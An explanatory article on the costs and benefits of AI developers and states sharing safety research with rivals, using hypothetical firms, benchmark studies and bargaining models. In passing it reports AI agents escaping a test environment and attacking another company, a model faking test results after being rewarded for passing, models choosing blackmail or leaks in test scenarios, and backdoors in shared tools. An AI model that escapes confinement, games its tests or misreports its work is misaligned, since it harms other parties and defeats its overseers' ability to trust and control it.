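# Sharing AI safety research between rivals and its effect on bargaining power

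## What does it mean for rivals to share AI safety research?

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Rivals share it when a company or government developing AI gives its findings to a competitor. The rivals may be companies that sell competing models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, chiefly the United States and China. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Sharing may prevent accidents. It may also help the competitor catch up, or leave the giver with less bargaining power in later negotiations.

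In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder sells an AI model that sometimes gives users misleading answers, such as a claim that a piece of software passed its tests when no test ran. Alder's researchers find a training method that cuts such answers from eight in a thousand to two. A rival, Birch, sells a model with the same fault. Alder must decide whether to give Birch the method.

The method is safety-relevant research, which here means methods, test results and incident reports that help prevent an AI system from causing harm by accident, misuse or loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the technical part of this field into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers safety methods that builders apply before release, including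 Alder's. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures that still occur. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

Casper and colleagues limit their subject to research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" allows for work that does both. If customers find Alder's retrained model more useful as well as more honest, the method has a capability externality, meaning that a safety technique has improved general performance as a side effect.

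### Five ways to share

Alder has more choices than handing over the method or keeping quiet.

| Form of sharing | What Birch receives | What Alder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The recipe, at the same time as everyone else | Its engineers' experience of making the recipe work |
| Private transfer of a method | The recipe, perhaps with help from Alder's engineers | A say over who else gets it, so long as Birch honours the terms |
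| Joint testing | A count of how often Birch's model misleads users in Alder's tests | The training method |
| Incident warning | Notice that a common training practice produces misleading answers | The remedy |
| Access to a model or tool | Use of Alder's software for spotting misleading answers | The code, and the ability to cut Birch off |

American and Chinese researchers already share work through publication. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that they collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that some of this work is on AI safety. But publishing a method makes it available to every competitor at once, and its owner cannot take it back.

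Joint testing gives away much less. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers it a shortcoming that the exercise covered only publicly released models. This limit probably also made the exercise easier to agree to, since neither company had to show the other its upcoming models.

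Incident warnings can be even narrower. They may cover near misses as well as actual harm. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats incident reporting as a safer subject for talks with China than technical methods. Access differs because the owner can limit it. For example, Anthropic first gave a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small set of trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences.

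An agreement to slow down together is different from sharing research. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that pursue a common goal in parallel and "collaboration" for parties that pursue it jointly. Two companies that both delay a release are coordinating, but they haven't necessarily learned anything from each other.

### What a transfer can change

If Alder shares its method, this may change the chance of an accident, the capability gap between the companies, what each knows about the other, and each company's bargaining position. A change in one of these need not come with a change in the others.

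An accident becomes less likely if Birch applies the method properly and does not respond by taking more risk elsewhere. A warning or a test result has the same effect only if Birch can use it to find a remedy.

The capability gap is how far the leading competitor (the leader) is ahead of the one behind (the laggard). Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which six American companies exchange safety information. He testified in 2026 that American models' lead over foreign ones, once 12 to 18 months, had shrunk to between four and six months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that advances the most capable systems everywhere from research that advances a rival in particular. A discovery that Alder and Birch make together could improve both their models equally and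 leave the gap unchanged, but sharing a method that Alder already uses can only help Birch catch up.

Sharing a method also reveals information about both sides. Birch learns something about how Alder trains its models, and Alder can guess from Birch's questions where Birch is having trouble. Between states, the exposure can reach well beyond AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a joint study of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which might require a government to describe the weak points of its own infrastructure. They also raise the separate risk that a hostile partner could plant a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in something the two sides build together.

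A party's outside option is what it would get if negotiations failed. The better that option is, the more the party can demand. For example, someone selling a flat who already has an offer of 300,000 dollars can turn down 290,000, but a seller who must move next week and has no other offer probably cannot. A bargaining asymmetry is a difference between two parties' outside options, or in how much each needs a deal, that shifts the terms in favour of one of them.

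Suppose Alder wants its rival Birch to admit outside inspectors before each model release. While only Alder has the method for training an honest model, it can offer Birch the method in exchange. Once Birch has the method, it can refuse the inspectors and still sell an honest model, so Alder must offer something else.

Being ahead in AI does not always give a state more bargaining power, because a rival may be able to stop it, however far behind that rival is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines devices that would enforce agreed rules on the chips that run AI. One design would let each bloc of participating states disable much of the others' computing power. This veto would be meant to give lagging states leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology, not for regular use.

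### Give it away, or ask for something back?

One argument for Alder simply giving Birch the method is that an accident at Birch would hurt Alder too. Casper and colleagues make this argument for both companies and countries, because harm from AI crosses borders and a few prominent accidents anywhere can turn the public against the technology everywhere. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety. RAND similarly argues that the United States may want to keep its competitors safer for its own safety, as it did when it shared technology with the Soviet Union for controlling nuclear weapons.

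A recent accident supports the premise that one developer's failure can affect other companies, including its competitors. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, later cited the episode when he called on the industry to slow down.

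The aviation comparison is weaker where safety wins customers. Casper and colleagues believe that sharing much of what safety researchers learn does little or no harm to the parties' competitive positions, but they also describe worries about reliability as a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. If so, a method that removes those worries is worth money, and Alder loses a selling point by sharing it.

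The opposing intuition is that nothing valuable should go to a rival without a return. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a compact version for states:

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

Here $U_i$ is the security of country $i$, $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's, and the positive number $\psi$ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If $\psi$ is 0.5, a gift that raises the rival's capability by ten points lowers the giver's security by five points, even though the giver's own capability is unchanged. Security therefore depends on relative gains, meaning how much one country gains compared with its rival. The paper's justification is that defeat by a stronger opponent is an immediate threat, while the danger from AI that acts against its makers' intentions is more distant.

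But the formula has no term for the harm that a rival's accident would do, so it cannot show whether a gift that prevents accidents is worth what the giver loses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) puts both concerns into one model of two competing firms. Until a disaster occurs, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with the other's. In the paper's proposed pattern of behaviour, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Fear of disaster can thus restrain a firm that cares only about profit. The model does not directly answer Alder's question, because safety in it advances at a fixed rate that neither firm can change.

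The two intuitions can conflict, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Alder's method would lower the chance that Birch's model causes a serious accident this year from 3 to 2 per cent. If such an accident would cost Alder 500 million dollars in lost trust and new regulation, and everyone together 10 billion, the reduction is worth 5 million to Alder and 100 million to everyone together. Suppose also that the improvement would draw business worth 20 million from Alder to Birch. Giving the method away would then leave Alder 15 million worse off, although the world as a whole would gain. If Birch paid 17 million for the method, both companies would be better off.

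A rival that demands something in return for its safety research may still care about preventing accidents. One argument for holding research back even rests on safety. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, argued in October 2026 that every month in which the United States keeps China from stealing its progress is a month gained for building safeguards, as reported in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. This argument holds only if the leader uses the time to build safeguards, and Whitesides was talking about stolen capabilities rather than safety methods shared on purpose. RAND raises the objection that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up sharply.

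### Why companies and states face different choices

Birch could plausibly pay Alder because companies in the same country can sign a contract and sue if it is broken. They must also obey antitrust law, which protects customers from deals between competitors. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing the benefits to competition with the harm.

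Felstead thinks that joint testing and the exchange of incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns. The risk grows when companies include release dates or pricing plans in technical exchanges, or agree to hold back a model, since a joint delay looks like a restriction of output. Alder can therefore probably send Birch the training method lawfully, but it would run a considerable legal risk if it asked Birch to postpone a model in return.

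People disagree about how much the law deters sharing. Just Security's contributors call antitrust fears a central obstacle and note that the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They quote Meserole's testimony on distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. He said members of his forum had cautiously discussed how to detect it, but antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The contributors, who had drafted an earlier proposal for legislation, support a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks that would protect collaboration on a list of serious AI risks.

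Officials have been less receptive to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, and Lehane said OpenAI did not need one. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance.

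Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, and a lawsuit already challenges alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes. Legal doubt is therefore a real deterrent to sharing, but a company that would rather keep its methods to itself anyway can also use it as an excuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference.

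Trade secrets are the other concern for companies. The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so publication ends the protection. Alder can share a secret privately and keep the protection if Birch signs a confidentiality agreement, but Alder then relies on Birch to honor the agreement and on its own ability to prove a breach.

Governments worry about military power as well as sales. Their main tool for controlling what companies share abroad is export control, which means requiring a license for transfers or banning them. Bucknall and colleagues describe how American researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and their research subject against a government list of controlled goods and software. Export controls can also apply to AI models. In 2026, the US government placed them on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, a more restricted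 model, for 18 days. If Birch were a Chinese company, Alder might need its own government's permission before it could consider the gift.

Joint work creates a risk of espionage because it brings a rival's people close to things they are not supposed to see. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips, for example, may also learn how its owner guards it. Suspicion can spread beyond joint work to trade. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter controls on AI chips after press reports of suspected Chinese intelligence activity around a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile held talks on AI, beginning with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

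A rival may also copy AI capabilities that nobody chose to share. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Contributors to Just Security warn that distillation does not reliably transfer a model's safeguards along with its abilities. A state that withholds its safety methods may therefore face a competitor that has copied much of its models' capability without most of their safeguards.

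## Which safety techniques also help a rival build more capable AI?

Some safety techniques improve a model's general performance more than others. Training a model to follow instructions can make it far more useful to customers, while agreeing on a definition of an AI incident probably doesn't improve any model. This side effect is called a capability externality, and for most techniques the only evidence about it is expert judgement.

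### Expert judgement of four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety research by rating, in words, four risks that a state would take if it worked on them with a rival.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
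| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and doesn't improve the system. The partners can also agree beforehand which properties to check, much as the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly over each other's territory only with sensors of a fixed resolution. The risks are higher if the partners build checking devices together, which may require close knowledge of each other's chips. A partner could also build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

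Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for assessing a model's risks before release. They received the lowest ratings because neither side learns anything from writing down what both already know. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies have sometimes used standards bodies to promote their own interests.

Infrastructure covers the computers and software that researchers use for safety work. A partner could tamper with a shared computing cluster or use it to train a dangerous model. But each partner can also more easily notice what its rival is doing on a shared system. Some shared software carries little risk of exposure. For example, Inspect, a testing package from the UK's AI Safety Institute, can run tests without revealing anything about a country's own infrastructure.

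Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testers often need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and a rival can use those techniques too, although the tests themselves do not make a model better. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain specialist knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though they do not advise against the other two. They offer no measurements, and they compare the areas' risks but not their benefits. Leaving out benefits matters most for protocols, because a protocol that contains nothing new to either side is safe to share but may not make the rival's models much safer.

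The ratings also depend on how carefully the partners choose what to work on. Verification is rated "minimal" partly because partners can leave out work that might reveal new properties of a model. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that similar care would make evaluations safer to share. For example, the partners could test for false or biased answers and leave out tests related to weapons.

None of the four areas covers training methods that change how a model behaves, even though Bucknall and colleagues use one such method, training on human feedback, as their example of a capability externality.

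### Training on human feedback

The classic demonstration is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-3 more helpful, honest and harmless. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks.

Researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used this second model to score GPT-3's answers automatically and adjusted GPT-3 to get higher scores.

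Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count roughly measures its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Some of this advantage came from GPT-3's poor grasp of instructions, which prompting could partly correct. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time.

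The training also made the model safer in several ways. On a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

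A lagging company with this recipe could therefore have offered a safer and much more attractive product. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original training back in.

The size of the capability externality therefore depends on how capability is measured. A commercial rival cares about what customers prefer, and by that measure the effect was large. A military rival may care more about what a model can do in the hands of an expert, who could have got more out of GPT-3 with careful prompts. The evidence is also specific to its time and setting, because the contractors judged answers to the kinds of request OpenAI's customers were making. OpenAI published the method long ago, so a company can no longer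 gain an advantage by withholding it.

### Do safety scores rise with general capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) attempted a broader measurement in *Safetywashing*, asking whether models that are better in general also score better on safety benchmarks (standard tests). The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined each model's scores into one number:

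$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ is the capability score of model $i$, and $B_{ij}$ is its result on test $j$, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights $w_j$ come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. The capability score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' test results.

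Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
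|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
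| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks are hardly distinguishable from them. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was worse in more capable models.

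These figures compare different models, so they do not measure the effect of a technique. Suppose Birch's next model is larger and makes fewer factual errors. This would fit the high correlation for TruthfulQA, but Alder still would not know whether a method for reducing errors would also make Birch's model better at writing software. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare the results, as Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3.

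The correlations still help in deciding what to share. Where safety rises with capability, the rival's problem will probably shrink as its models improve, so sharing a safety technique does less good. A technique aimed at such a problem may also work by making the model more capable overall. Research on sycophancy is more promising to share because greater capability does not seem to fix the problem, so a solution would give the rival something it could not get just by building a larger model.

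### What later studies change

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It found that scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than they tracked one another. Privacy and unsafe behaviour scores correlated negatively with capability, so more capable models tended to do worse on these. The general pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

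Their results cast doubt on Ren and colleagues' inference from three benchmarks that bias is largely separate from capability. BBQ-accuracy, a common measure of bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ asks, for example, which of two people is strong when the text gives no clue. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype about men or because it reasons badly.

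Desai and colleagues found that the results of two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an AI model to grade answers than if both were described as measuring the same thing. A low correlation between a safety test and a capability test may therefore be partly due to a difference in grading.

Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores that weight safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. Scores based only on how often a model recognises safe records had a correlation of 0.16. With only the first nine models, the second correlation had been 0.85, so a study of a few models can be badly misleading.

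Wang and colleagues also gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), although they were better at completing ordinary tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general capability.

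Researchers disagree about whether human preference is a measure of capability or of alignment. *PropensityBench* measures capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had earlier used the same rating as an alignment benchmark, a test of whether a model does what people want. InstructGPT is hard to classify for the same reason.

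### Interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, might let Birch discover that its model has learned to hide mistakes. It might also show Birch why the model fails at a task, and so how to improve it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) calls interpretability dual-use for this kind of reason. The paper proposes a safety fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a limit, following the approach of Ren and colleagues.

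Such a filter would be hard to apply to interpretability. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their method also compares scores across models rather than measuring the effects of research projects. The common claim that interpretability research helps improve capabilities is plausible but unmeasured.

Better control over a model may also help a rival do harm, even if it doesn't make the model more capable. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse because they give whoever holds the model finer control over its behaviour. It recommends looking for techniques that prevent an AI takeover without giving such control. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but it opposes a halt to alignment research because poorly aligned models endanger people too.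 A democracy sharing alignment techniques with an authoritarian rival would need to consider the risk of misuse even if the capability gap stayed the same.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test checks, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks and which developers later built into some products. A rival that received a method like this along with a safety test would also have gained a way to get better performance from its own models.

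Scores on tests of a dangerous ability can guide a rival that wants that ability. WMDP, for instance, uses questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that bear on weapons and attacks. A weapons programme could track its progress with the same score that a safety team tries to lower. This concern is somewhat smaller because the scores correlate strongly with capability, so a rival would probably acquire much of the knowledge just by improving its models in general.

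Alder could avoid most of these drawbacks by keeping the questions private and giving Birch only the results. To do this, Alder would need access to Birch's model, which Birch may not want to give. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test data private, which could let Birch test its model without seeing Alder's questions.

### Safeguards against misuse

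Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around a refusal. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did somewhat worse on all three jailbreak tests they used. They also cite earlier methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

A safeguard can even make a product less attractive. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) compared models' results on eight safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the main benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude. Birch might therefore lose customers if it adopted a crude safeguard from Alder. A safeguard that blocks only harmful requests would be worth much more to both companies.

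Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that how strictly models refuse requests was almost unrelated to how truthful they are, so a shared technique that improves one should not be expected to improve the other.

Safeguards may help a rival in a way that capability tests don't measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, either in products or in automated research, so unsolved safety problems may hold back capability. Suppose Birch cannot sell its file-management agent because it sometimes deletes company files. If Alder shares a monitor that stops the deletions, Birch can sell the agent, even though its capability test scores have not changed.

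Sharing a safeguard can also weaken security. If Alder tells Birch exactly how its monitor works and both use it, a leak at Birch could help attackers evade both rivals' monitors. The risk is smaller if Alder shares general training methods rather than a list of what the monitor looks for.

### Incident reports

Of the techniques discussed here, incident reports probably do the least to help a rival build more capable AI. Suppose Alder tells its rival, Birch, that rewarding a model for passing software tests taught it to fake the results. Birch can then check its own training for the same fault. It may also avoid paying for a failed training run, a modest benefit to its business.

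The main drawback for Alder is that the report shows Birch that Alder rewards its models in this way and that one of them was faulty. Alder can leave out details, but a vague warning is harder to act on. Bucknall and colleagues see a case for agreeing on what counts as an incident and who should receive which information. They note that public databases of AI incidents miss failures that companies keep to themselves, because the databases rely on news articles.

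### How much can the recipient use?

A rival may gain less from a technique than its description suggests. Ouyang and colleagues published their method, but a company following it would still have had to find suitable raters and prompts, and to collect new rankings for its own model. OpenAI had hired 40 contractors using a screening test, and it took most of its prompts from people using an earlier version of its model. The contractors then ranked answers from OpenAI's own models.

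Some of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. For example, an experienced engineer may notice that raters are rewarding long answers instead of correct ones. If Alder sends its engineers along with the method, Birch gets more safety and probably more capability too. Simple inventions depend less on such help. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, were simple enough for the United States to explain to the Soviet Union without revealing sensitive weapons information.

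Other techniques depend on a particular model. Alder's researchers might find the internal pattern that appears when Alder's model conceals a mistake, but Birch's model may represent concealment differently, in which case Birch would have to repeat much of the search. Birch could still benefit from knowing that such a pattern exists and how Alder looked for it.

Even a test can lose its value when another group uses it. Desai and colleagues' rankings agreed fairly well with those of an earlier project, HELM, on ten benchmarks (0.74) but poorly on four others (0.25), probably because HELM had included worked examples in its prompts, which affected how models formatted their answers. The formatting problem was real, but the exact figures mean little because only three models appeared in both projects.

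In a second example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to shorten a test by selecting the 25 questions that best distinguished between models. When they chose the questions using half of the models and a standard statistical fit, the questions kept only 28 per cent of their measured power to distinguish between models in the other half. Adjusting for the small number of models raised this to 68 per cent. Alder could easily write down such an adjustment, but only if its engineers realised that Birch needed to know about it.

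### The techniques compared

Training on human feedback is the only technique whose safety benefit and side effect on capabilities have both been measured directly. The benchmark correlations give some support to the judgement about misuse safeguards.

| Technique | Safety benefit to the recipient | Capability externality | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Measured: more truthful and less toxic answers, no clear change in bias | Measured: high, since people preferred a model less than a hundredth of the size | Judged: the training recipe and how the developer guides its raters |
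| Interpretability | Judged: may uncover hidden faults | Judged: uncertain, possibly high | Judged: how the giver's models work, if the findings come from them |
| Verification methods | Judged: mostly indirect, by making agreements easier to trust | Judged: minimal | Judged: minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Judged: modest where both sides already know the content | Judged: minimal | Judged: minimal |
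| Shared research infrastructure | Judged: makes safety experiments easier | Judged: minimal to moderate | Judged: moderate |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Judged: warn of a danger before release | Judged: minimal to moderate, mainly through methods for drawing out performance | Judged: moderate, and greatest for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Safeguards against misuse | Judged: fewer harmful answers, perhaps with more needless refusals | Judged: low on tests, higher if they make a model fit to sell | Judged: clues to getting round the giver's own safeguards |
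| Incident reports | Judged: help avoid a known failure | Judged: minimal | Judged: the giver's faults and some of its training practices |

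## How does giving a technique away change the next bargain, and for how long?

A safety technique can strengthen a rival's bargaining position even if it doesn't raise the rival's scores on capability tests. If Alder gives Birch a method that makes Birch's model fit to sell, Birch needs a deal with Alder less and can hold out for better terms. The size of this effect depends on what each company would have without a deal.

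### Dividing the gains from a deal

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are negotiating over a joint testing service, to which Alder would contribute its method for training honest models. With a deal, they would earn a combined 100 million dollars a year. Without one, Alder would earn 40 million and Birch 20 million, which are their outside options.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind. Each party's gain is its share of the total minus its outside option, and Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Let $S$ be the total with a deal, $a$ the giver's outside option, $b$ the recipient's, and $x$ the giver's share:

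$$\max_x \; (x-a)(S-x-b)$$

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so $x - a = S - x - b$. Solving for the giver's share gives:

$$x = \frac{S + a - b}{2}$$

Alder therefore gets 60 million and Birch gets 40 million, so each is 20 million better off than it would be without a deal.

Now suppose Alder gives Birch the method during the talks. Birch can then sell a more honest model on its own, so its outside option rises to 30 million. The deal is still worth 100 million, because Birch would have received the method under the deal anyway. Alder's share falls to 55 million.

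But Alder may also benefit from fewer accidents at Birch. If customers come to trust AI models more as a result, the deal might be worth 106 million, and Alder might earn 44 million without a deal. Alder's share would then return to 60 million.

| Millions of dollars a year | Total with a deal | Alder's outside option | Birch's outside option | Alder's share | Birch's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
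| No gift | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Gift helps only Birch | 100 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Gift also makes accidents rarer | 106 | 44 | 30 | 60 | 46 |

In general, the giver's share changes by half the rise in $S$, plus half the rise in $a$, minus half the rise in $b$. A gift therefore does not reduce the giver's share in the next bargain if the rises in $S$ and $a$ together are at least as large as the rise in $b$. The figures here are invented, and a real gift could easily meet or fail this condition.

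Nash's solution also assumes that both parties know each other's outside options and will keep any deal they make, but rivals often cannot rely on either assumption.

### Why safety techniques are hard to sell

Alder could try to avoid a loss by selling the method instead of giving it away. Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why this is difficult in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until it has the information, but by then it has no need to pay. This problem is known as Arrow's disclosure paradox.

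Suppose Alder asks $17 million for its method, which would be worth $30 million to Birch. Half of the similar methods Birch was offered in the past turned out to be worthless on its models. Arrow suggests that a buyer in this position may go by the average value of such information in the past. Here the average is $15 million, so Birch refuses, although both companies would have gained from the sale.

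Alder could show Birch that the method cuts misleading answers from eight in a thousand to two, without explaining how. This would help justify the price, but it would also tell Birch that training can solve the problem. Arrow gives a similar example in which one inventor discovers that a metal resists heat. Another inventor may then test chemically related metals, and in doing so would already be using the first inventor's discovery.

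The paradox disappears if the seller can enforce rights over how others use the information. Alder could let Birch examine the method under a contract that requires payment if Birch uses it. Arrow thought such rights could never be complete, because it is hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Any productive use of information also partly reveals it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

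He also argued that once information exists, society does best if everyone can have it for no more than the cost of passing it on. But free distribution gives nobody a reason to pay for the research. This problem is probably smaller for safety methods that a developer needs for its own products, since Alder would have wanted an honest model even if it could never sell the method. It is larger for research that mainly protects outsiders.

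### When one concession leads to another

A rival strengthened by one concession may use that strength to demand another. The political scientist James Fearon modelled this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), using two states that bargain over territory. In each round, state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous round, so giving up land weakens state 2 in every later round.

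Fearon found that state 2 makes the first concession rather than fighting at once, so long as the states can divide the territory as finely as they like and a small transfer only slightly changes the odds of winning. State 1 takes the territory in slices, each just small enough that state 2 would rather accept the loss than fight.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. If $x_t$ is state 1's share in round $t$, then:

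$$x_t = x_{t-1} + c(1-\delta)^2$$

Here $c$ is the harm a war would do to state 2, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much the states value the next round compared with the present one. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and a war would harm state 2 as much as losing the whole territory's benefits for two rounds, so $c$ is 2. State 1 then gains 2 per cent of the territory in each round.

If territory had no effect on military strength, state 1 could demand 20 per cent at once but nothing more later. State 2 therefore resists much harder when a concession would weaken it in future. Even so, after ten rounds of such concessions it has given up the same 20 per cent, and the demands continue until it has nothing left.

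How the slicing ends depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning when the two sides are roughly equal. In one of Fearon's examples of a weak effect, with a slope of one half, a state with a third of all resources would win a war 42 per cent of the time. If the slope were 2, it would win only 17 per cent of the time. With a weak effect, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal division, because a state that gives ground loses power slowly and becomes more determined to keep what remains. With a strong effect, the state that starts with less eventually loses everything or nearly everything.

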